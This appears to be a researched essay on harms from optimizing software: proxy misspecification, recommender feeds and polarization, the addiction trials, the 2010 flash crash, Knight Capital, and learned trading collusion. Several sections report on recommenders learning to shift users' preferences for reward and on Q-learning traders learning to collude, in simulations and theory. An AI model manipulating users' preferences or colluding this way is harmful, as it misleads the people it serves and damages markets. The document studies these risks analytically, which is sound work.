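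If the state of the world eventually stops changing, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum, just as *y* fell to 0 in Russell's example of a system that maximizes only *x*. As long as one of these attributes is above its minimum, the optimizer can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

That outcome might be tolerable if the floors on the uncounted attributes were high or the gains elsewhere were large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states when it is not. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that unlimited gains in one attribute cannot keep making up for losses in another. Under that condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, provided the uncounted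 attributes can fall far enough. Without the condition, at least one incomplete proxy can be maximized without such a collapse.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses a content recommender as an example. In its model, people care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are finite, the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the recommender maximizes, because diversity is difficult to measure and well-being extremely difficult.

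For example, if revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the squares add up to 100 and utility, the sum of the four, is 16. The optimizer raises revenue and quality equally and lowers the other two equally. Utility rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. If the optimizer continues until diversity and well-being fall to 0, revenue and quality end at √50, about 7.07 each, and utility drops to about 14.1. A company that watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout, even while utility fell.

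In this example, moderate optimization raises utility, which falls below its starting value only after revenue and quality have both passed 7. By then the proxy has made about 99% of its possible gain. The theorem applies to an optimizer that never stops and a proxy that never changes, but companies revise their ranking formulas often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can end up better off if the designer keeps updating the proxy as conditions change. The result is therefore a good reason to expect harm from a fixed and incomplete measure, but it cannot be used to estimate how much harm any actual platform has caused.

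The proof does not depend on what the optimizer knows. It would apply equally to a system that understood people perfectly and to one that understood nothing, as long as both could raise the proxy by the same amount.

The theorem also does not identify what a social-media proxy will leave out. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) proposes three mechanisms that together push feeds towards anger, envy and outrage. One is that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A model scored on predicting behaviour will therefore learn mostly about these reactions.

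Another mechanism is the feedback loop, in which a post that gets early attention ranks higher and so gets more. Lerman's example is MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs got most of the attention, but the popular songs varied widely between identical copies of the site. People's opinions of a song when they couldn't see its popularity were a poor predictor of its success. The site sorted songs by a fixed rule, so this loop arose without the software optimizing anything.

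The remaining mechanism appears only at scale. When millions of people see posts that provoke them, they learn to write posts that provoke others, and everyone gets a distorted idea of their opponents. This is plausible, but Lerman's paper argues for it without testing it. The paper attributes both political polarization and poor mental health among teenagers to the same causes, though it acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media harms mental health at all.

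### Can a recommender learn to change its users?

In the toy feed, the viewer's tastes stay the same. Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that a recommender rewarded for clicks over a long period will learn to change people's tastes, because some people's clicks are easier to predict than others'. He thinks recommenders already in use have done this, and that it helped make people's political views more extreme.

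A third item shows how it could happen. Item C holds the viewer for only 2 minutes, but anyone who has seen it then watches B for 9 minutes instead of 5. A recommender that scores each slot separately never chooses C, because 2 minutes is less than 5. A recommender rewarded for the total over two slots gets 5 + 5 = 10 minutes by showing B twice, but 2 + 9 = 11 by showing C and then B.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning (training by reward), can find the better sequence by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of all the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves that estimate towards

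*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the two-slot example, showing C first is worth 2 + 9*γ* and showing B first is worth 5 + 5*γ*, so the program learns to start with C if *γ* is above 0.75. It needs no theory of persuasion. It only needs records in which long viewing times tend to come after C.

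Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a simple media recommender. A standard Q-learning program learned to shift the simulated users' preferences through its recommendations and to exploit the shift. They also argue that the usual remedies for similar kinds of tampering would not work against this one.

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, judged a simulated recommender's choices by several sets of user preferences. It scored 7.49 by the preferences users held at the time, which it had helped to form, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with and −1.09 by those they would have developed under random recommendations. The researchers then trained a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. It scored only 5.28 by current preferences,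 so a company that asked only whether users liked their feeds today would have preferred the recommender without the penalty. But it scored 6.21 by the starting preferences and 4.57 by those users would have developed under random recommendations.

A recommender may not need to plan ahead to change what its users want. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that a simple predictive algorithm, depending on how engineers train it, can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

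All these results come from simulations or theory. The experiments show that an ordinary algorithm will exploit changeable preferences if users have them, but researchers built those preferences into the simulated users. To confirm Russell's claim about deployed systems, someone would have to show that a real feed causes lasting changes in its users and that the algorithm learned to do this because the changed users brought in more reward. Field experiments have produced some evidence of lasting change, but none of those described below tests why the algorithm behaves as it does.

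### What feeds promote

The best evidence that a real feed can resemble the toy one comes from Twitter, before it became X. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The preregistered analysis found that the ranking amplified emotional tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose.

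Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This produced less anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. So stated preferences are a proxy too, and can leave out something that matters, such as hearing from people one disagrees with.

An audit like this measures exposure and immediate reactions. It doesn't show whether months of such tweets make people more hostile. Researchers have to change people's feeds and measure their hostility over time to find that out.

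### What happened when researchers changed the feed

The largest attempt to measure the effects of these recommenders took place around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues moved a random selection of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Users given the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

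*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes related experiments in which researchers removed reshared posts, removed political advertisements, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes either. These results are hard to dismiss because the samples were large and people's feeds changed substantially.

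However, they tested only the effect of removing the algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of adding it. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could compare switching the algorithm on with switching it off.

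Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but switching it on moved people's answers across all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These people became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Party allegiance, hostility to the other party and well-being did not change significantly in either group.

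Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm on had a different effect from turning it off because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations, and people who saw conservative activists' posts began to follow them. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. Anyone who then turned the algorithm off would still see posts from those accounts. If something similar happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect it, because the participants had already used the algorithm for years.

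This explanation is persuasive but not certain. People had originally chosen the chronological feed themselves, and they may differ from other users in ways that no survey measured. Only about 1,200 participants were in the group where effects appeared. A conservative shift is not in itself a harm, and whether someone considers it one probably depends on their politics. The experiment does establish that about seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed shifted the opinions of people who had not been using it. The researchers did not follow anyone who switched the feed on and then off again, so their results only suggest that the shift would last.

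A lasting shift would confirm only part of Russell's claim. A program that only predicted today's clicks would also promote activists whose posts get many replies, although it would gain nothing from changing people's views. The company's choices may also matter. Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, although they note that an earlier study found Twitter favouring right-wing content before Elon Musk bought it. Outsiders have rarely been able to separate these causes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of ranking on X, points out that earlier audits measured what algorithms promoted without examining their internal parts.

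Two other experiments changed the ranking instead of replacing it with a chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension on the feeds of 1,256 X users over ten days to move posts up or down if they expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. This changed how warmly users felt about the opposing party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. American partisan hostility has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, according to Stray and colleagues, so the change was equal to about three and a half years of that trend. It is less clear how long it lasted.

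Stray and colleagues ran the larger of the two experiments, on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025 they gave 9,386 people either the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives, such as promoting posts that appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. Together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered an index of polarization by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

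The results for viewing time are relevant to the toy feed. People with the alternative rankings spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So divisive posts do not always hold people longest, and a company might sometimes reduce hostility without losing any of its audience.

Together, these experiments suggest that ranking has small effects on adults' political feelings and sometimes none. But they probably miss some effects, because each one changed the feeds of a few thousand people while the rest of the country kept theirs. If politicians and newspapers have become angrier because angry posts spread further, both the treatment and control groups are exposed to that anger, and comparing them will not reveal it. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform that changed its ranking for everyone would reduce polarization more than their extension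 did, partly because the people who write posts would adapt. That is reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

### Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar

Critics of recommenders often cite the much graver case of Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Facebook was then the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, and it carried a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hate and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Facebook agreed later that year that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence. Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's ranking had amplified the hatred and contributed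 substantially to the atrocities.

The killings had other causes too. Soldiers carried them out on their commanders' orders, and the army ran its own covert propaganda operation on Facebook. Serious violence against the Rohingya had also broken out in 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online.

Nobody knows how much of the violence would have happened if Facebook had shown the same posts in chronological order. To estimate this, researchers would need records of who saw which posts and why, and even those would not show what led a particular soldier or neighbour to take part. It is reasonable to believe that Facebook helped spread the hatred, and its ranking likely made this worse. But Myanmar is a poor example of harm from software alone, because the propagandists knew whom they were attacking.

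### What the trials over addictive design decided

In 2026 American courts began to hear claims that social-media companies had harmed children by making their products addictive. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff (Fortune, 2026). She was 20 and said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and, according to Good Morning America, split ten to two on every question.

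The jury awarded $6 million. Half was compensation, and half was punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, 2026, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*).

No other case over addictive design that reached a courtroom in 2026 has produced a verdict. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a twelfth of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. The settlement ended a federal trial in its second week. Its terms also include a firm cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on showing "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A second Los Angeles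 trial ended on 2 November, during jury selection, when Snap settled with both plaintiffs (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case concerned misleading users about safety and failing to protect children from predators.

The Los Angeles verdict is some evidence that harm occurred, because the jurors spent weeks hearing both sides. But a civil jury only has to find a claim more likely true than not, and in California only nine of the twelve jurors have to agree. A substantial factor in an injury need not be its main cause. The jury also considered only one person's history, which is little evidence of how many other children social media has harmed. A settlement is even weaker evidence, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial whether or not the claim is true.

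Scientists still disagree about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health in general. After the verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta has an interest in saying so, but some critics with no such interest also say the verdicts went beyond the science, among them Techdirt, in *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). Studies consistently find that young people who use digital platforms more have worse mental health, as Lerman notes, but unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more. The feed experiments on X and on the three platforms together found no effect on well-being, but their participants were adults, so they do not settle the question for teenagers.

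It is also hard to tell how much of the alleged harm recommenders caused. The plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles case complained of endless scrolling and of Snapstreaks, which count the days in a row that two friends have exchanged messages (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Both follow fixed rules and would work much the same in an unranked feed. A verdict about a platform's design as a whole therefore doesn't show how much of any harm came from these features and how much from the program that chooses the posts.

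### Recommenders that contain language models

The recommenders in the older studies are plausible examples of software that does not understand what it affects, but many of the newest ones are not. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest write in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025) that recommenders increasingly combine older machine learning with generative models. A language model may turn each post into numbers that capture its meaning, or choose the recommendations itself.

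One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested used a language model to find posts in which a politician or group takes a position that people associate with the other side. Another promoted posts that a model judged both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Unlike a click predictor, which can work without information about what a post says, these rankings needed that information, and their designers wanted them to act on how a post might affect its readers. People disagree about whether language models understand anything, but by the definition used here, a system that represents its likely effect on readers and chooses posts accordingly comes much closer to understanding than one that only counts the minutes people spend.

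Recommenders that use language models can do harm in new ways. Herlihy and colleagues describe a study of a restaurant recommender that used a language model to converse with its users. When a user's name had ties to the Black community, it tended to suggest cheaper restaurants. The bias came from associations the model had learned about people. A program with no information about names or race could not have had those associations, so a simple recommender that ranks by clicks or viewing time is better evidence against the grounding requirement.

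## How did trading programs run out of control?

Trading programs can do damage much faster than recommenders, and they leave better records. Exchanges record the time of each order and trade, so investigators can follow a collapse second by second, although they rarely see the programs' code. The two best-documented cases are the American market crash of 6 May 2010 and Knight Capital's losses of 1 August 2012. A program that followed a fixed rule caused Knight's losses, and another probably set off the 2010 crash. Programs that learn how to trade can also harm other traders, but most of the evidence for that comes from simulations.

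### Programs that trade by rule

An investor who tries to sell a very large holding all at once will usually drive the price down before finishing. An execution algorithm is a program that splits such an order into many small ones and sends them to market according to a rule, which may depend on the price, the time of day or how much other people are trading.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. The term has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). Many of them buy from sellers and resell moments later, making a small profit on each trade. They avoid holding much for long, so they can absorb a large seller's orders only briefly.

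### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, wrote the fullest account of the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. Traders had been nervous about Greek government debt all day. By 2.30 pm in New York, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

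At 2.32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its portfolio against a further fall. It used an algorithm that was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes this time.

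High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them while the fund's program was also selling, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. They then began passing contracts rapidly to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, and standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

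One second later, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Some individual shares fell even further. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell them had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move. When the systems paused at about 2.45, staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue, and many firms withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms posted only because they were required to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2.46 to one cent at 2.49 and were back at $39.51 by 2.50. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2.40 levels, but most shares had recovered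 by about 3 pm.

### How trading volume fed the selling

The fund's program based its selling pace on recent trading volume. This is reasonable on a normal day, because heavy trading usually means many people are willing to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But if fast traders resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

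The program's own sales also add to the volume. Suppose that other people would trade *B* contracts a minute anyway, and that fast traders resell each contract from the program *k* times within the minute. If *V*ₜ is the total volume in minute *t*, the program sells 0.09*V*ₜ in the next minute, and

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *B* + 0.09(1 + *k*)*V*ₜ

With no reselling, volume settles at *B*/0.91, about 10% above *B*. With five resales per contract, it settles at *B*/0.46, a little over twice *B*, so the program sells about twice as fast as it would without reselling. Above about ten resales per contract, 0.09(1 + *k*) exceeds 1 and volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. Real traders do not resell at a constant rate, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the feedback can speed up a sale considerably even when volume settles.

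Fast selling also wasn't enough by itself to bring the price down. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. After the pause it sold the other 40,000 by about 2.51, at more than twice that pace, while the price rose rapidly. The price had fallen earlier because there were too few buyers, and they came back after the pause.

The program multiplied recent volume by 0.09 and sent orders, and it would have done the same if the price had fallen by half. It was not optimizing anything, though whether following such a rule counts as pursuing a goal is a separate question.

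### Who or what caused it?

Waddell & Reed denied that its trades had been disruptive. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company pointed out that the E-mini had rallied during its sale, which is true of the sale's last few minutes. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The daily share is not very informative, because a sale the market could easily absorb over a day may be too large for twenty minutes. Much of the volume during the sale also came from fast traders who were not going to keep what they bought.

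In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. Some of the more than 15,000 accounts bought and sold all day while holding little, and the researchers classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 made about a third of all trades in the days before the crash. The researchers measured second by second how these traders' holdings moved with the price, and found no significant change in that pattern while the price was collapsing.

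Slides for an earlier version of *The Flash Crash* go further and state that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. This is probably right if it means they did not start it. But behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day can be harmful when buyers are scarce, and their sale of 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with a further drop in price.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. By the regulators' count, long-term investors as a group sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought before the pause, and these intermediaries could hold at most a fifth of that. Much of the rest went to traders who bought futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, give suggestive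 evidence that this trading between markets broke down, leaving the fund to rely on buyers in the E-mini alone.

In 2015 American authorities accused another person, Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London. Sarao practised spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed a few very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the lowest asking price and moved them with the market so that nobody would buy from him. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on the day of the crash these orders made up 20–29% of all contracts on offer. The program changed them more than 81,000 times. Sarao cancelled them at 2.40, a minute before the steep fall began.

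Sarao admitted in a settlement to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, but a defendant may have good reasons to settle even if some of the findings are wrong. In a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the E-mini's complete order book to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relationship to later price movements. They judged it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused the crash and thought the regulators' original explanation fitted the data. They could not rule out that some trading programs were reacting to distant orders, because the owners keep those programs secret. In 2020 a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

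Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues that modern markets resemble nuclear power plants, because their parts interact in complicated ways and trouble in one spreads quickly to others. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a single cause. It seems most likely that the fund's sale set off the crash in a market already short of buyers and that the fast traders made it worse, although no one can test this by rerunning the afternoon without the sale.

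### Knight Capital's missing stop

The cause of Knight Capital's loss is much less in doubt. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program called SMARS, which took each customer order (the "parent" order) and sent out one or more smaller "child" orders to fill it. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, so that its customers could use a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. The new code was supposed to replace it, but a technician forgot to copy the code to one server, and nobody checked.

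Power Peg had once been safe because it counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, an order that reached Power Peg would make it send child orders indefinitely.

On the morning of 1 August, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or almost 19,000 trades for each order. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. Its own trading had moved many of the prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost over $460 million getting out of these positions, slightly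 more than its first estimate of $440 million.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and no one acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. By the end, the positions added up to about 3,300 times the limit.

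Staff also made the problem worse. While SMARS was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, so orders arriving at those servers set off Power Peg there too.

SMARS did not optimize anything either. It had no measure of profit to increase, and it did not learn from its trades. It repeated an instruction because Knight had disconnected the count that should have stopped it, much as Morris's worm kept multiplying because its check for existing copies was too weak.

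The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). The loss was far more serious for the firm, which needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

### Programs that learn to collude

A learning program can find ways of trading that nobody wrote into it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several such programs into a simulated market. The programs learned to earn more than they would have by competing, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

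Each program used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that found the more profitable sequence of videos in the recommender example. According to Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, the market was an extended version of a standard 1985 economic model of trading on private information. In each round, the programs learn something about an asset's value and choose how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, which partly hides the programs' trades. Large informed orders move the price towards the asset's true value and use up the profit. The programs therefore earn most as a group if they all trade cautiously, but each could gain for a while by trading more heavily than the rest.

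Dou and colleagues identify two ways that the programs come to trade cautiously. One is a price trigger. If the last price suggests that somebody traded heavily, the programs trade heavily too, which reduces everyone's profit and so discourages any program from trading heavily in the first place. This happens when there is little random trading, which makes the price a fairly reliable sign of what the others did, and when many investors ignore information about the asset's value.

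The other mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, works when prices are noisier and comes from a flaw in how the programs learn. Suppose a program estimates that cautious trading earns 6 and heavy trading earns 7. These are the correct averages, but luck adds or subtracts 10 whenever it trades heavily. After each round, the program replaces its estimate for the action it took with the average of the old estimate and the latest result. If it trades heavily and has bad luck, it gets 7 − 10 = −3, and the new estimate is (7 − 3)/2 = 2. The program then switches to cautious trading, and its estimate for heavy trading stays too low unless it experiments again. Good luck would have raised the estimate to 12, but the program would then have kept trading heavily until bad luck lowered it. Errors that discourage heavy trading therefore tend to last longer than errors that encourage it,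 and when every program undervalues heavy trading in this way, they all profit from the mistake.

Prices that contain less information and leave other traders worse off are harmful, whether or not the behaviour behind them is called collusion. The over-pruning result shows that a group of programs can produce such prices without any of them representing the others, or even learning correctly what is profitable. Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, so there can't be any without an agreement. He has a point about the word, and American antitrust law also generally looks for an agreement.

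We can learn little from the simulation about how often this happens on real exchanges. The programs used a simple learning method and trained against similar programs in a market whose rules never changed. Real firms use different methods, face changing conditions and can retrain a program whose results they dislike. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence in a real market outside finance, German petrol stations. Where only two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had apparently adopted pricing software but not after only one had. The researchers had to infer from the stations' prices which ones used the software, so this evidence is also indirect.

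In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that they profit from periods of market stress and act to make such periods more likely. It also warned that many firms might rely on similar models and so trade in the same direction at once. It presented both as risks, not as events it had observed. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, reported more reassuring results that year. They repeated, with language models, a laboratory experiment on herding that earlier researchers had run with people. The models mostly relied on their own information and followed the crowd less than the people had. Learned collusion and herding are different problems, however, and a model that avoids one may still engage in the other.

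### How large were the losses?

The crash of 2010 briefly cut the value of shares by as much as $1 trillion, but they recovered almost all of it within half an hour. The Dow closed about 3% down, not far below its level before the sudden fall. Exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., including sales of Accenture shares for a cent. Trades at half the normal price stood, but the buyers gained what the sellers lost. The lasting financial loss was therefore much smaller than $1 trillion, though the damage to investors' confidence is hard to measure.

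Knight's loss was permanent, but people have lost far more through bad decisions. Traders at JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in the same year betting on companies' debts, more than thirteen times as much as Knight. Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 when it closed the unauthorised positions of one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. A trading desk at Morgan Stanley lost about $9 billion on American mortgages in 2007 and 2008. In 2021, banks lost more than $10 billion when the investment firm Archegos could not pay for its bets. Computers and mathematical models contributed to several of these losses, but people chose the positions and kept them for weeks or months.

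Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute that SMARS was out of control, so managers who might have stopped a bad trader after a week had less than an hour to stop the software.

Trading programs can also do harm by carrying out a person's mistake. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls should have blocked the whole order, but they stopped only $255 billion of it, and the rest went to an execution algorithm. The algorithm worked as intended and sold $1.4 billion of shares, and European share prices fell sharply before the trader cancelled the order.

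A larger episode followed in cryptocurrency markets in October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Many traders bet with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically close a bet when the price moves too far against it. Closing it usually means selling, which can push the price down far enough to force the next sale. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of bets in about a day, a figure that measures the size of the bets, not traders' losses. The tariff threat would have lowered prices anyway, but as in 2010, fixed rules made the fall worse by adding sales when buyers were scarce.

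### Do circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading after a large price move, so that people can check what is happening and buyers can return. American exchanges adopted market-wide breakers after October 1987, when the Dow fell by almost 23% in a day. Portfolio insurance, a strategy that required investors to sell more as prices dropped, had contributed to that fall.

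The safeguard that paused trading in 2010 covered only futures. The exchange's system paused trading when standing orders would have set one another off and moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause.

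The timing is good evidence that the pause helped. CME Group also pointed out in testimony that futures stopped falling at that moment while shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. But Aldrich and colleagues found that something else changed at nearly the same time. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Just after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label those reports as late. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices to trust. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary, and even if it is right, the pause may also have been necessary.

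The same afternoon also provided evidence against some pauses. When individual firms' systems paused on their own, the remaining traders had fewer buyers, and share prices became absurd. A pause seems to help more when it stops the whole market at once.

None of the market-wide circuit breakers for shares went off in 2010. Under the rules then, only a 20% fall would have stopped trading after 2.30 pm, and the market was down 9–10% at its lowest. The SEC and the exchanges soon introduced five-minute pauses for any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013 exchanges have also kept each stock's trades within a band around its recent average price. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now triggers the first market-wide halt, which lasts 15 minutes.

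Circuit breakers have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds sold for much less than the shares they owned were worth, partly because traders could not value a fund while its shares were not trading. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the breaker. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell while they still can, so a breaker can speed up the fall that triggers it.

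The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days, the S&P 500 closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the halt. A breaker is meant to keep trading orderly, not to hold prices up, and investors had real news to react to, so the further losses don't necessarily mean it failed. Nothing like the one-cent trades of 2010 happened again.

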